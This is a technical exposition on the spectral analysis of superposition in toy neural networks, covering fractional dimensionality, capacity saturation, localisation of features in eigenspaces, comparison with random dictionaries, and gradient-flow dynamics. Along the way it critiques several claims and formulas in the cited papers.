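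Physicists call this measure the local density of states. The matrix they use is the Hamiltonian, whose eigenvalues are the possible energies of a system. The ordinary density of states, which *The Kernel Polynomial Method* defines with equal weight on every eigenvalue, corresponds to the global spectrum. The local density of states of a particular state weights each energy by the squared overlap between that state and the energy's eigenvector. *A spectrum adaptive kernel polynomial method* (2023) averages the local densities of random states to estimate the global density. *Network Density of States* (2019) applied both densities to graphs.

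Physicists often need the local density for matrices that are too large to diagonalise. *Quantum Percolation in Disordered Structures* (2009) describes how to approximate it from the numbers ⟨i|Tₘ(H)|i⟩, where H is the rescaled Hamiltonian, i is a site of the system and Tₘ is a polynomial. Computing these numbers requires only repeated multiplication by H. Using finitely many polynomials blurs each peak, so a low value at some energy can mean either that the site has little weight there or that there is no eigenvalue nearby. A dictionary usually avoids this problem because F has only d rows, and an ordinary computer can exactly diagonalise a matrix with a few thousand rows.

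An important limit of the analogy is that F is a sum over the features themselves, whereas a Hamiltonian usually describes a system independently of the state under study. Each feature therefore adds |wᵢ|² along its own direction to the crowding that μᵢ measures, so the mean of μᵢ can never fall below |wᵢ|².

### Moments and total overlap

The mean of μᵢ has a direct meaning in terms of overlaps. Multiplying F = Σₑ λₑPₑ by itself r times produces only terms in which all the projections are the same, since the others vanish. So Fʳ = Σₑ λₑʳPₑ, and therefore

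wᵢᵀFʳwᵢ = Σₑ λₑʳ |Pₑwᵢ|²

Dividing by |wᵢ|² turns the squared lengths on the right into shares:

mean of λʳ under μᵢ = wᵢᵀFʳwᵢ / |wᵢ|²

Ivanov and colleagues prove this rule for every whole number r ≥ 1 and write κᵢ for the mean itself, the case r = 1. Since F is the sum of wⱼwⱼᵀ over all features,

|wᵢ|²κᵢ = wᵢᵀFwᵢ = Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

The right-hand side is the sum of the feature's squared overlaps with the whole dictionary, including the overlap with itself, |wᵢ|⁴. Subtracting this term leaves the interference with other features:

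Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ · wⱼ)² = |wᵢ|²(κᵢ − |wᵢ|²)

In set B, the feature (1, 1)/√2 has a mean of ½ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 1.5 and a squared length of 1, so its interference is 0.5, all from its overlap of 0.71 with (1, 0). The third feature of set A has κ = 1 and no interference.

If the eigenvalues are known, the moments also determine the shares. When the eigenvalues are 2 and 1, F − I is the projection onto the eigenspace for 2 and 2I − F is the projection onto the eigenspace for 1, so the share of a length-1 feature at 2 is κᵢ − 1. With more eigenvalues, the projection onto one eigenspace is p(F), where p is a polynomial that equals 1 at that eigenvalue and 0 at the others. The share can then be computed from the moments of μᵢ.

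According to Ivanov and colleagues, the mean can change during training either because the eigenvalues drift or because a feature shifts some of its squared length from one eigenspace to another. Rotating the perpendicular pair to get from set A to set B changes the means only in the second way. The means of the two rotating features move from 2 and 1 to 1.5 each, while F stays the same.

### The overlap of a pair, one eigenspace at a time

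The same projections split the overlap between two features. Writing each as the sum of its pieces and dropping the products of pieces from different eigenspaces, which are zero, gives

wᵢ · wⱼ = Σₑ (Pₑwᵢ) · (Pₑwⱼ)

Two features that share no eigenspace are therefore perpendicular. Ivanov and colleagues state this as a rule that features interact only within shared eigenspaces.

Two features can interfere only if they share an eigenspace, but sharing one doesn't guarantee that they interfere. The features (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 in set B both have half their squared length in each eigenspace. Their horizontal pieces contribute +½ to the overlap and their vertical pieces contribute −½, so the overlap is zero. Features can also be perpendicular within a single eigenspace. If we add (0, −1) to set A, F doubles every vector in the plane, so the whole plane is one eigenspace containing all four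 features. The features pointing right and up still don't overlap.

The measures do set a limit on the overlap. Within each eigenspace, the dot product of two pieces is at most the product of their lengths, so

|wᵢ · wⱼ| ≤ |wᵢ| |wⱼ| Σₑ √(pᵢₑpⱼₑ)

For (1, 0) and (1, 1)/√2 in set B, the limit is √(1 × ½), or about 0.71, which equals their overlap. For the other two features, the limit is 1 but the overlap is 0. So two measures can rule out a large overlap but can't confirm one.

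How much interference this rule excludes depends on the dictionary. In a random dictionary with n ≥ d, F has d different eigenvalues and every feature has a nonzero share at each of them. Any two features then have every eigenspace in common, so the rule excludes nothing. It becomes informative when features concentrate on few eigenspaces, which the algebra allows but does not require.

Cancellation between eigenspaces affects individual pairs but not a feature's total. The piece of wᵢ in eigenspace e has squared overlaps with all features that sum to λₑ|Pₑwᵢ|². When one squares the full overlaps wᵢ · wⱼ, cross terms between eigenspaces also appear, but these sum to zero over j because F sends each eigenspace to itself. Hence

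Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)² = Σₑ λₑ|Pₑwᵢ|²

For (1, 1)/√2, the horizontal piece contributes 2 × ½ = 1 and the vertical piece contributes 1 × ½ = ½. The total of 1.5 equals the sum of the feature's squared overlaps, which are 0.5 with the first feature, 1 with itself and 0 with the third. The spectral measure thus shows exactly how much of a feature's total overlap arises in each eigenspace, but not which features it overlaps with.

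### The fraction of a dimension

The mean eigenvalue also gives a simple form for the fractional dimensionality, which Elhage and colleagues introduced four years earlier without using eigenvalues. They began with a ratio for the whole layer. In their toy models, a feature has a squared length near 1 if the network represents it and near 0 if not, so Σ|wᵢ|² roughly counts the represented features, and d/Σ|wᵢ|² is the number of dimensions per feature. As they varied the sparsity, this ratio stayed close to 1 or to ½ over whole ranges instead of changing smoothly. To find out what individual features were doing, they defined

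Dᵢ = |wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ · wⱼ)²

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length 1. They describe the denominator as the number of features that share the dimension in which feature i lies. By the moment rule, this denominator is the mean of μᵢ, so

Dᵢ = |wᵢ|² / κᵢ

The denominator of Dᵢ is the sum of the squared components of all features along the line through wᵢ, and the numerator is wᵢ's contribution to that sum. Dᵢ is therefore the feature's share of its own direction. If no other feature has a component along the line, Dᵢ is 1. If k features of equal length all lie on the line, pointing either way, each has a fraction of 1/k. If two features of lengths 2 and 1 share a line, its eigenvalue is 4 + 1 = 5 and their fractions are 4/5 and 1/5. In each case the fractions for the line add up to 1, so it makes sense to call them fractions of a dimension.

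The values for the two example sets are:

| Feature | Share at 2 | Share at 1 | Mean κ | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A: (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Set A: (−1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Set A: (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Set B: (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Set B: (1, 1)/√2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.5 | 2/3 |
| Set B: (1, −1)/√2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.5 | 2/3 |

The mean of a distribution lies between its smallest and largest values, so the eigenvalues and a feature's length restrict Dᵢ to a range. With eigenvalues 2 and 1 and length 1, the range is from ½ to 1. Each feature's position in this range depends on how the features are arranged. In the family that connects sets A and B, the rotating features have D = 1/(1 + cos²t) and 1/(1 + sin²t), which are 0.57 and 0.80 at t = 30°.

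Dᵢ is at most 1, because a feature is a single vector, and it does not measure how many eigenspaces the feature spreads over. In the table, the features with D = 2/3 spread over two eigenspaces, while those with D = ½ or D = 1 each lie in only one.

Dᵢ also doesn't measure how strongly the network represents a feature. Multiplying all of W by a nonzero constant changes |wᵢ|² and κᵢ by the same factor, so it doesn't change Dᵢ. A feature perpendicular to all others has Dᵢ = 1 even if its length is 0.01. At length zero, Dᵢ is undefined and is usually set to 0, the limit for a vector that shrinks along almost any direction. Papers that use Dᵢ should therefore also report |wᵢ|².

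In the proof of the first theorem in *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov and colleagues at one point mistakenly divide |wᵢ|² by the mean of 1/λ instead of the mean of λ. For (1, 1)/√2 this would give 1/(¾) = 4/3, which is impossible. The formula in their main text is correct.

### Capacity as a share of variance

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) calls the same quantity capacity and also gives it a statistical interpretation. Suppose that the feature strengths xⱼ are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and that Wᵀ reads them from the activation without a ReLU. As in the toy model, the reading for feature i is then the sum of its own signal |wᵢ|²xᵢ and the interference terms (wᵢ · wⱼ)xⱼ. The variance of the reading is proportional to Σⱼ(wᵢ · wⱼ)², of which xᵢ contributes |wᵢ|⁴. So Dᵢ is the share of the reading's variance that comes from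 feature i, and it equals the squared correlation between xᵢ and its reading. In set A the reading for the first feature is x₁ − x₂, and half of its variance comes from x₁. In set B the reading for the second feature is x₂ + 0.71x₁, and two thirds of its variance comes from x₂. D is strictly signal divided by signal plus noise, although Ivanov and colleagues compare it to a signal-to-noise ratio.

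The formula for Dᵢ gives all features the same weight, so it understates the damage from interference by features that vary much more than others. Wᵀ is also not always the best linear read-out. The best one explains a share of the variance equal to the feature's leverage, wᵢᵀF⁺wᵢ, which is never smaller than Dᵢ.

A ReLU can make a bigger difference. The opposite features in set A have the lowest D in the table, yet the ReLU removes their interference when only one of them is active. D doesn't reflect this because it squares the overlaps, which discards their signs. A low D means that a feature shares its direction with other features, which hurts a linear reading but not necessarily the network.

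In one toy model, though, the capacities account for all of the interference. Scherlis and colleagues trained a network to predict the single number Σvᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The network computes d linear combinations of the features, squares them and adds them up with a constant. For independent features with mean 0, variance 1 and fourth moment k (the mean of xᵢ⁴), the expected squared error is

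(k − 1) Σᵢ (|wᵢ|² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

once the constant has its best value. The second sum equals Σᵢ |wᵢ|⁴(1/Dᵢ − 1). So the error depends only on the lengths of the features and their capacities, and no other detail of the arrangement matters.

Capacity can therefore be treated as a limited resource divided among the features. Raising Dᵢ slightly, with the lengths fixed, lowers the error at the rate 2|wᵢ|⁴/Dᵢ², which equals 2κᵢ² because the mean eigenvalue κᵢ is |wᵢ|²/Dᵢ. If this rate differed between two features that both share dimensions, the network could reduce its error by shifting capacity from one to the other, so the rates must be equal at the optimum. All features that share dimensions in the optimal network thus have the same mean eigenvalue, whatever their importance. More important features have longer vectors, and their Dᵢ is larger in proportion to |wᵢ|².

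We call this common mean κ. Scherlis and colleagues show that a feature receives a whole dimension if vᵢ exceeds κ and none if vᵢ is below 2κ/(k − 1). Features between these thresholds share dimensions. This middle range exists only if k is greater than 3, and sparsity is one way to make k that large. If each feature is zero most of the time and otherwise uniform on an interval around zero, then k = 9/(5q), where q is the probability that the feature is active. Sharing is then possible only if q is below 0.6.

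This argument supports treating D as a resource that training allocates, but it relies on the squared activation. In Elhage and colleagues' ReLU model, the loss also depends on the signs of the overlaps, so two arrangements with equal lengths and equal capacities can have different errors. Scherlis and colleagues still found broadly similar behaviour in the two models. Both leave out unimportant features, give important ones their own dimension, and represent those of intermediate importance in shared dimensions when they are sparse.

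### From one feature to the layer

Fractional dimensionality is closely related to the participation ratio, one of the global counts of dimensions. Written in terms of features, the participation ratio of F is

(Σλₖ)² / Σλₖ² = (Σᵢ |wᵢ|²)² / Σᵢ Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

Restricting both sums over i to a single feature gives |wᵢ|⁴/Σⱼ(wᵢ · wⱼ)², which is Dᵢ. This is the feature's squared length divided by the mean eigenvalue under its own spectral measure. Likewise, the quantity for the layer is the total squared length of its features divided by the mean eigenvalue under the average of their measures, weighted by squared length.

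When all n features have length 1, the double sum in the denominator is the sum of 1/Dᵢ, so

participation ratio = n² / Σᵢ (1/Dᵢ)

The sum of 1/D is 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 for set A and 2 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 5 for set B, so both give 9/5 = 1.8. The global spectrum therefore determines the average of 1/D over equally long features, but not the individual values of D or their sum. The sum of D is ½ + ½ + 1 = 2 for set A and ½ + ⅔ + ⅔ = 11/6, or about 1.83, for set B.

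The eigenvalues do place limits on this sum, even when the lengths differ. Scherlis and colleagues prove that the total capacity cannot exceed the number of dimensions, and their argument gives the rank of W as the limit. The participation ratio is a lower limit. To see this, write |wᵢ|² as the product of |wᵢ|²/√Dᵢ and √Dᵢ and apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

(Σ|wᵢ|²)² ≤ (Σ|wᵢ|⁴/Dᵢ)(ΣDᵢ)

The first factor on the right is the double sum of squared overlaps, and dividing by it gives

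participation ratio ≤ ΣDᵢ ≤ rank of W

For the example sets, the total must lie between 1.8 and 2. Set A reaches 2, and set B comes close to 1.8. If a dictionary's participation ratio is near its rank, its features must be using nearly all of the available capacity. If the ratio is far below the rank, the eigenvalues only loosely constrain the total.

The totals differ even between features that have the same D. Each of the three colour vectors at 120 degrees has its whole measure at 3/2, so D = 1/(3/2) = ⅔, the same as for (1, 1)/√2 in set B. D cannot separate the two cases because it uses only the mean of the measure, but the second moment does. Since wᵢᵀF²wᵢ = |Fwᵢ|², the variance of μᵢ is

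|Fwᵢ|² / |wᵢ|² − κᵢ²

The variance is 2.25 − 2.25 = 0 for a colour vector and 2.5 − 2.25 = 0.25 for (1, 1)/√2. The colour vectors have a total capacity of 2, the full dimension of the plane. In set B, two of the three spectral measures have positive variance, and the total capacity is 1/6 less than 2.

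## When a feature occupies a single eigenspace

The shortfall of 1/6 in set B comes entirely from the two features that lie partly in each eigenspace. Ivanov and colleagues call a feature localised if its spectral measure has all its weight on a single eigenvalue, and delocalised if the weight is spread over several. They prove that if the fractional dimensionalities in a dictionary add up to its rank, a condition they call capacity saturation, then every feature is localised. They also report that trained toy models come close to saturation. How much this tells us about a model depends on how close a random dictionary of the same size would come to saturation.

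### Scores for localisation

Training rarely places a feature exactly in one eigenspace, so an analysis needs scores for how nearly it does. Four are useful:

- The largest share is the maximum of pᵢₑ over all eigenspaces e.
- The effective number of eigenspaces is 1 / Σₑ pᵢₑ². It equals k if the feature divides its squared length equally among k eigenspaces.
- The coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation of λ under μᵢ, divided by the mean κᵢ.
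- The slack is σᵢ = 1 − Dᵢ/ℓᵢ, where ℓᵢ = wᵢᵀF⁺wᵢ is the feature's leverage. It also equals 1 − 1/(mean of λ × mean of 1/λ), where both means are under μᵢ.

For a localised feature, the largest share and the effective number are 1, and the CV and the slack are 0. For other features, the scores can disagree considerably:

| Spectral measure | Largest share | Effective number | CV | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
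| All at one eigenvalue | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Half at 2, half at 1 (set B) | 0.50 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Half at 1.01, half at 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.005 | 0.00002 |
| 99% at 1, 1% at 100 | 0.99 | 1.02 | 4.95 | 0.49 |
| 99% at 1, 1% at 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.10 | 0.49 |

The largest share and the effective number ignore the distances between eigenvalues. They are the same for a feature split between eigenvalues 1 and 1.01 as for one split between 1 and 2, although F stretches the two halves of the first feature almost equally. In practice, eigenvalues that would be equal in a perfectly trained model usually come out slightly different, so the features appear to spread over several eigenspaces. Anyone who computes shares must therefore decide how close two eigenvalues have to be to count as one. Ivanov and colleagues measure localisation by the average largest share in a group of features, but their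 definition doesn't specify this tolerance.

The CV and the slack need no tolerance of this kind, but they are sensitive to small shares at distant eigenvalues. The CV is affected mainly by distant eigenvalues that are large. A small share at eigenvalue 100 gives the same slack as an equal share at 0.01 if the rest is at 1, because exchanging λ and 1/λ leaves the product of the two means unchanged. When the measure covers only a narrow range, the slack is approximately the square of the CV.

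One can compute the CV without finding any eigenspaces. Since F multiplies each piece Pₑwᵢ by λₑ,

Fwᵢ − κᵢwᵢ = Σₑ (λₑ − κᵢ) Pₑwᵢ

The pieces are perpendicular, so the squared length of this vector is the sum of (λₑ − κᵢ)²|Pₑwᵢ|². Dividing by |wᵢ|² gives the variance of λ under μᵢ. Therefore

CV = |Fwᵢ − κᵢwᵢ| / (κᵢ|wᵢ|)

The right-hand side is the relative error in treating wᵢ as an eigenvector of F with eigenvalue κᵢ. No other multiple of wᵢ is closer to Fwᵢ, so the CV measures how far wᵢ is from being an eigenvector with any eigenvalue. For the feature (1, 1)/√2 in set B, Fw is (2, 1)/√2 and κw is (1.5, 1.5)/√2. The difference has length 0.5, and dividing by κ = 1.5 gives 1/3, as in the table.

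### Leverage as an upper limit on fractional dimensionality

The matrix F⁺ in the definition of leverage is the pseudoinverse of F. It divides by λₑ in each eigenspace where F multiplies by λₑ, and it sends to zero whatever F sends to zero. The leverage is therefore

ℓᵢ = Σₑ |Pₑwᵢ|²/λₑ = |wᵢ|² × (mean of 1/λ)

while Dᵢ is |wᵢ|² divided by the mean of λ. To compare them, write each share as a product of two factors and apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

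1 = (Σₑ √(pᵢₑλₑ) √(pᵢₑ/λₑ))² ≤ (Σₑ pᵢₑλₑ)(Σₑ pᵢₑ/λₑ)

The right-hand side is the product of the mean of λ and the mean of 1/λ. Since this product is at least 1, Dᵢ is at most ℓᵢ. Equality requires √(pᵢₑλₑ) to be the same multiple of √(pᵢₑ/λₑ) in every eigenspace, so λₑ must have the same value wherever the feature has a positive share. Therefore Dᵢ = ℓᵢ exactly when wᵢ is an eigenvector of F.

If capacity is interpreted as the share of a feature's variance that a linear read-out explains, the inequality compares the best read-out, which explains ℓᵢ, with the read-out along wᵢ, which explains Dᵢ. The best read-out is along F⁺wᵢ, which gives less weight to crowded directions. For (1, 1)/√2 in set B, it points along (½, 1), closer to the less crowded vertical axis, and raises the explained share from 2/3 to 3/4. If wᵢ is an eigenvector, F⁺wᵢ points in the same direction as wᵢ, so both read-outs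 explain the same share. The slack is the fraction of the attainable explained variance lost by reading along the feature's own vector. In set B it is 1 − (2/3)/(3/4) = 1/9 for the two delocalised features and 0 for (1, 0).

### Saturation and localisation as one condition

The leverages of all features have a fixed sum. Writing wᵢᵀF⁺wᵢ as the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of F⁺wᵢwᵢᵀ and adding over i gives

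Σᵢ ℓᵢ = tr(F⁺F) = r

where r is the rank of W. The last step holds because F⁺F is the projection onto the span of the features, and the trace of a projection is the dimension of the space onto which it projects. In set B the leverages are 1/2, 3/4 and 3/4, which add up to 2.

The saturation theorem follows. Each Dᵢ is at most ℓᵢ, and the ℓᵢ sum to r, so the Dᵢ sum to r only if every Dᵢ equals its ℓᵢ, which makes every feature an eigenvector of F. Conversely, if every feature is an eigenvector of F, then every Dᵢ equals its ℓᵢ and the Dᵢ sum to r. Features of length zero have no spectral measure and contribute nothing to either sum.

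Ivanov and colleagues write in their abstract that "capacity saturation forces spectral localization". Saturation does imply localisation, but neither causes or explains the other, because they are two descriptions of the same property of a dictionary. Neither implies superposition. For example, a dictionary of d perpendicular features in d dimensions is saturated and all its features are localised, but no two of them overlap.

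The condition applies to the dictionary as a whole. An individual feature can be localised in an unsaturated dictionary, like (1, 0) in set B. But a dictionary can't have exactly one delocalised feature. A delocalised feature adds cross terms between different eigenspaces to the sum of wᵢwᵢᵀ. F has no such cross terms, so at least one other feature must cancel them. In set B, the features (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 contribute cross terms of +½ and −½.

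The observation behind the theorem dates back to 2022, when Elhage and colleagues remarked that the fractional dimensionalities seemed to add up to the number of dimensions when a model packed its features efficiently. That year, Scherlis and colleagues called a matrix "efficient" if it uses all of its available capacity, and found that the features of such a matrix always fall into blocks that don't interfere with each other. Ivanitskiy and colleagues credit Ivanov's group with showing that such arrangements, in which each block is a tight frame, maximise the fractional dimensionality.

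Saturation also implies that the capacities of the features in an eigenspace add up to a whole number. The squared lengths of the features in eigenspace e add up to λₑ times its dimension. If all of them are localised, each has Dᵢ = |wᵢ|²/λₑ, so their fractional dimensionalities add up to the dimension of the eigenspace. Scherlis and colleagues point out that a large block can divide its capacity among its features in many ways, while small blocks restrict the division because each must hold a whole number of dimensions. But the model can rescale small blocks separately without changing any feature's capacity. In their network with squared activations, all features that share dimensions belong to one large block, so localisation does not require small groups of features.

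Scherlis and colleagues argue that training leads to saturation whenever extra capacity always reduces the loss and every division of capacity within the limits is possible. This holds in their squared-activation network but can fail in a network with a ReLU, which removes negative interference. For example, at b = 0, if the second and third features of set B are reversed, the set reconstructs inputs with one active feature without error, as set A does, although its total capacity is 11/6 instead of 2. The loss on such inputs therefore does not favor the saturated arrangement.

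Set A does have the lower expected error on inputs with two active features. If the strengths of the two features are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the expected squared errors over the three possible pairs add up to 1/3 for set A and about 0.43 for the reversed set B. With three features, inputs with two active features are (1 − S)/S times as common as inputs with one. They are equally common at S = 0.5 and about a hundred times rarer at S = 0.99, so in this small example the pressure towards saturation weakens as the features become sparser.

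### Dictionaries close to saturation

Exact saturation is too much to expect from a network after finitely many training steps. The appendix of *Spectral Superposition* therefore derives bounds for dictionaries that nearly reach it. They start from an exact expression for the missing capacity:

r − Σᵢ Dᵢ = Σᵢ ℓᵢσᵢ

Each feature's share of the shortfall is its leverage times its slack. In set B, the two delocalised features each contribute ¾ × 1/9 = 1/12, which adds up to the whole shortfall of 1/6.

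Now suppose that a dictionary falls short of its rank by a fraction ε, and consider all features whose slack is at least τ. Their leverages add up to some number L, so they account for at least τL of the shortfall. The whole shortfall is εr. Hence

L / r ≤ ε / τ

In set B, ε is (1/6)/2 = 1/12. Features with a slack of at least τ = 1/9 can therefore hold at most (1/12)/(1/9) = 3/4 of the leverage. The two delocalised features hold (3/4 + 3/4)/2 = 3/4, so the bound is exact. In a dictionary at 99% of saturation, features with a slack of 10% or more can hold at most a tenth of the leverage.

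This bound limits leverage, not the number of features. Features with short vectors can each have very little leverage, so many of them could be delocalised in a nearly saturated dictionary. Ivanov and colleagues say at one point that only a few features delocalise, but that claim needs a count, which the bound doesn't provide.

A different bound covers features whose measures stay within a band of eigenvalues. If all the eigenvalues in μᵢ lie between a and b, with a greater than zero, then (λ − a)(b − λ) is never negative. Dividing by λ and rearranging gives

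λ + ab/λ ≤ a + b

so the mean of λ plus ab times the mean of 1/λ is at most a + b. The sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the square root of their product. The product of the two means is therefore at most (a + b)²/(4ab), and the slack satisfies

σᵢ ≤ ((b − a)/(b + a))²

For a = 1 and b = 2 the limit is 1/9, which the delocalised features of set B reach.

Ivanov and colleagues use this result to define a middle category, band-localised features, which spread over several closely spaced eigenvalues and so have little slack. But the bound also implies that near-saturation can result from nearly equal eigenvalues alone, without any feature being localised. If all positive eigenvalues of F lie within 10% of some central value, every feature has a slack of at most 1%, however it divides its squared length among their eigenspaces, and the total capacity is at least 99% of the rank.

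### The sweep of toy models

To see how close trained models come to saturation, Ivanov and colleagues trained 3,200 toy models with the ReLU architecture of Elhage and colleagues. Every model had 1,024 features of equal importance and sparsity. The sweep combined 32 widths from 16 to 512 dimensions with 50 sparsity levels from 0 to 0.99 and two random seeds, which produced 3,276,800 feature vectors.

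The total capacity was close to the number of dimensions throughout. W kept its full rank, so the shortfall came from slack rather than unused dimensions. The shortfall was larger at high sparsity, where some features spread more widely over the spectrum. This is consistent with the weaker pressure towards saturation in the three-feature example, although that example is too small to establish the cause.

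The total capacities and localisation scores are shown only graphically. The text describes the slack as minimal but gives no number, so it doesn't show whether a typical sparse model reaches 99% of saturation or 95%.

Ivanov and colleagues also tested a consequence of localisation. If a group of features lies in one eigenspace with eigenvalue λ, then Dᵢ = |wᵢ|²/λ, so a plot of Dᵢ against |wᵢ|² should be a straight line with slope 1/λ. They fitted a line for each group and compared the quality of the fit and the error in its slope with the group's average largest share. They report a strong relationship between the fit of the slope and the sparsity of the features, and a similar linear pattern in models with 256 dimensions whose features differed in sparsity. They present these results, too, only in plots.

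The straight line is weaker evidence than it seems. The equation Dᵢ = |wᵢ|²/κᵢ holds for every feature by definition, so the test can only detect whether the features in a group have the same mean eigenvalue and whether that mean equals λ. Both are almost guaranteed when all the eigenvalues are close together.

Localisation in the densest models also has a simpler explanation. Without sparsity, the toy model behaves much like a linear network. If all features have the same variance and importance, any W with perpendicular rows of length 1 is optimal for a linear network. Then F = WWᵀ is the identity, so the whole activation space is one eigenspace and every feature is localised, whatever its direction. Elhage and colleagues noted that features take arbitrary directions in this regime. Features can therefore be perfectly localised at zero sparsity without being arranged in any meaningful way.

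### Comparison with random vectors

*Spectral Superposition* argues from the closeness of the total capacity to d, but a random dictionary can come close too. A simple calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how close. Take n random vectors of length 1 in d dimensions. The squared overlap of a vector with itself is 1, and its squared overlap with each of the others averages 1/d. The sum of squared overlaps in the denominator of Dᵢ is therefore about 1 + (n − 1)/d, which gives

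Σᵢ Dᵢ ≈ dn / (n + d − 1)

The exact average is slightly higher because the denominator varies a little from vector to vector, but for 1,024 vectors the difference is only a fraction of a percentage point. For some of the widths in the sweep, the formula gives:

| Dimensions d | Total D of 1,024 random unit vectors | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15.8 | 98.6% |
| 64 | 60.3 | 94.2% |
| 128 | 113.9 | 89.0% |
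| 256 | 205.0 | 80.1% |
| 512 | 341.6 | 66.7% |

Random vectors use nearly all of the capacity at 16 dimensions but only two thirds of it at 512. They use more than 90% at the seven smallest of the 32 widths in the sweep, up to 112 dimensions. A trained model that is close to saturation at 512 dimensions must therefore have learned a non-random arrangement of its features.

Random vectors come close to saturation when they far outnumber the dimensions, because their directions average out. Every direction becomes about equally crowded, so the eigenvalues of F lie close together and every feature has little slack. The features are still far from localised. In a random dictionary with n much larger than d, the squared shares of one feature add up to about 3/(d + 2) on average. For 16 dimensions this is 1/6, so a typical feature is effectively spread over about six eigenspaces, although its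 slack is only about 1.4%. Largest shares near 1 would therefore be much stronger evidence of an arrangement than near-saturation is, provided that the analysis doesn't merge unequal eigenvalues into one eigenspace.

The table assumes that the model represents all 1,024 features with vectors of equal length. Many toy models represent fewer and leave the rest with vectors near zero, which contribute almost nothing to the total, so n should be the number of represented features. Elhage and colleagues found about two represented features per dimension over a wide range of sparsity in their models with 400 features and 30 dimensions, or about 60 represented features in all. Sixty random unit vectors in 30 dimensions would reach 60/89, or 67% of capacity, whereas 400 would reach 93%. The same total capacity can therefore be strong or weak evidence, depending on how many features the model represents.

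Near-saturation is informative only when d is not much smaller than the number of represented features. In the sweep, this is true of the wide models and of narrow models that leave out most of their features, but not of narrow models that represent many features per dimension, which is more common when sparsity is high. A fuller test would compare each trained model's features with random vectors of the same lengths.

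### How features move between eigenspaces during training

During training, the mean eigenvalue of a feature changes at the rate

dκᵢ/dt = Σₑ pᵢₑ dλₑ/dt + Σₑ λₑ dpᵢₑ/dt

Ivanov and colleagues call the first sum eigenvalue drift and the second mass transport, where "mass" means squared length. These two sums, together with changes in |wᵢ|², determine how Dᵢ changes.

Such changes can be abrupt. In one toy model whose features all ended up in opposite pairs, Elhage and colleagues saw the fractional dimensionalities of some features jump between fixed values and swap places. The loss dropped suddenly at the same moments.

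If the rotation from set A to set B continues to 90 degrees, two features swap roles. The feature that began opposite (1, 0) ends up alone on the vertical axis, and its D rises from 1/2 to 1. The feature that began on that axis takes its place, and its D falls from 1 to 1/2. The total capacity falls from 2 to 1.87 at 30 degrees and 1.83 at 45 degrees, then returns to 2. A feature that moves gradually between eigenspaces with different eigenvalues is delocalised on the way, so by the saturation theorem the total must then lie below the rank. This loss can be avoided only if the eigenvalues become equal, so that the two eigenspaces merge.

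How training produces these movements is easiest to see in the Gram matrix M. The toy model's output depends on W only through M = WᵀW and b. If the weights follow the gradient of the loss L continuously, dW/dt = −∇L, then M follows

dM/dt = −(MΦ + ΦM)

where Φ is the matrix of derivatives of L with respect to the entries of M, plus its transpose. In the toy model, and with a factor of ½ in front of the loss,

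Φᵢⱼ = −(average of δᵢxⱼ + xᵢδⱼ over the inputs)

δᵢ is Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) when the reading of feature i before the ReLU is positive, and zero otherwise. A positive Φᵢⱼ means that a larger overlap between features i and j would increase the loss.

The eigenvalues and the projections Eₑ onto the eigenspaces of M then change at the rates

dλₑ/dt = −2λₑ tr(EₑΦ) / (dimension of eigenspace e)

dEₑ/dt = Σ_{f≠e} [(λₑ + λ_f)/(λ_f − λₑ)] (EₑΦE_f + E_fΦEₑ)

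*Spectral Superposition* gives the projection formula with two different signs. The version above is its Theorem 19. A corollary and the formula for mass transport have λₑ − λ_f in the denominator, which would move every feature in the wrong direction. A two-feature example confirms Theorem 19. Let M be diag(2, 1), so that the features are perpendicular, and let Φ have zeros on the diagonal and a positive number φ off it. Under the flow of M, the overlap changes at the rate −(2 + 1)φ = −3φ, which is negative, as it should be when a larger overlap would increase the loss. By Theorem 19, the off-diagonal entry of the projection for eigenvalue 2 changes at the rate 3φ/(1 − 2) = −3φ. The projection for eigenvalue 1 changes by the opposite amount, so the overlap changes at the rate 2(−3φ) + 1(3φ) = −3φ, which matches the flow of M. With the other sign, gradient descent would increase the overlap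 and therefore the loss.

The diagonal entry (Eₑ)ᵢᵢ measures how much of feature i belongs to eigenspace e, and it is related to the share by (Eₑ)ᵢᵢ = pᵢₑ|wᵢ|²/λₑ. With the correct sign, it changes at the rate

d(Eₑ)ᵢᵢ/dt = Σ_{f≠e} 2[(λₑ + λ_f)/(λ_f − λₑ)] (EₑΦE_f)ᵢᵢ

Because λ_f − λₑ is in the denominator, the projections for two nearly equal eigenvalues can change very quickly. When the eigenvalues are equal, the formula no longer applies, and only the projection onto their combined eigenspace is well defined. So a feature's shares in eigenspaces with nearly equal eigenvalues can fluctuate a lot during training while its slack and D hardly change.

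The projections stop moving if EₑΦE_f is zero for every pair of different eigenspaces. Ivanov and colleagues call this a spectral fixed point and state that tight frames satisfy the condition when all features have the same sparsity. Their proof relies on a symmetry among the features that not every tight frame has. They put the result under the heading of stability, but in the main text they only hypothesise that these arrangements remain stable under gradient descent.

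Training need not stop at a spectral fixed point, because the eigenvalues can still drift. The shares of a delocalised feature then change too, since pᵢₑ is proportional to λₑ(Eₑ)ᵢᵢ. Only a localised feature keeps its measure on one eigenvalue, and that eigenvalue can move.

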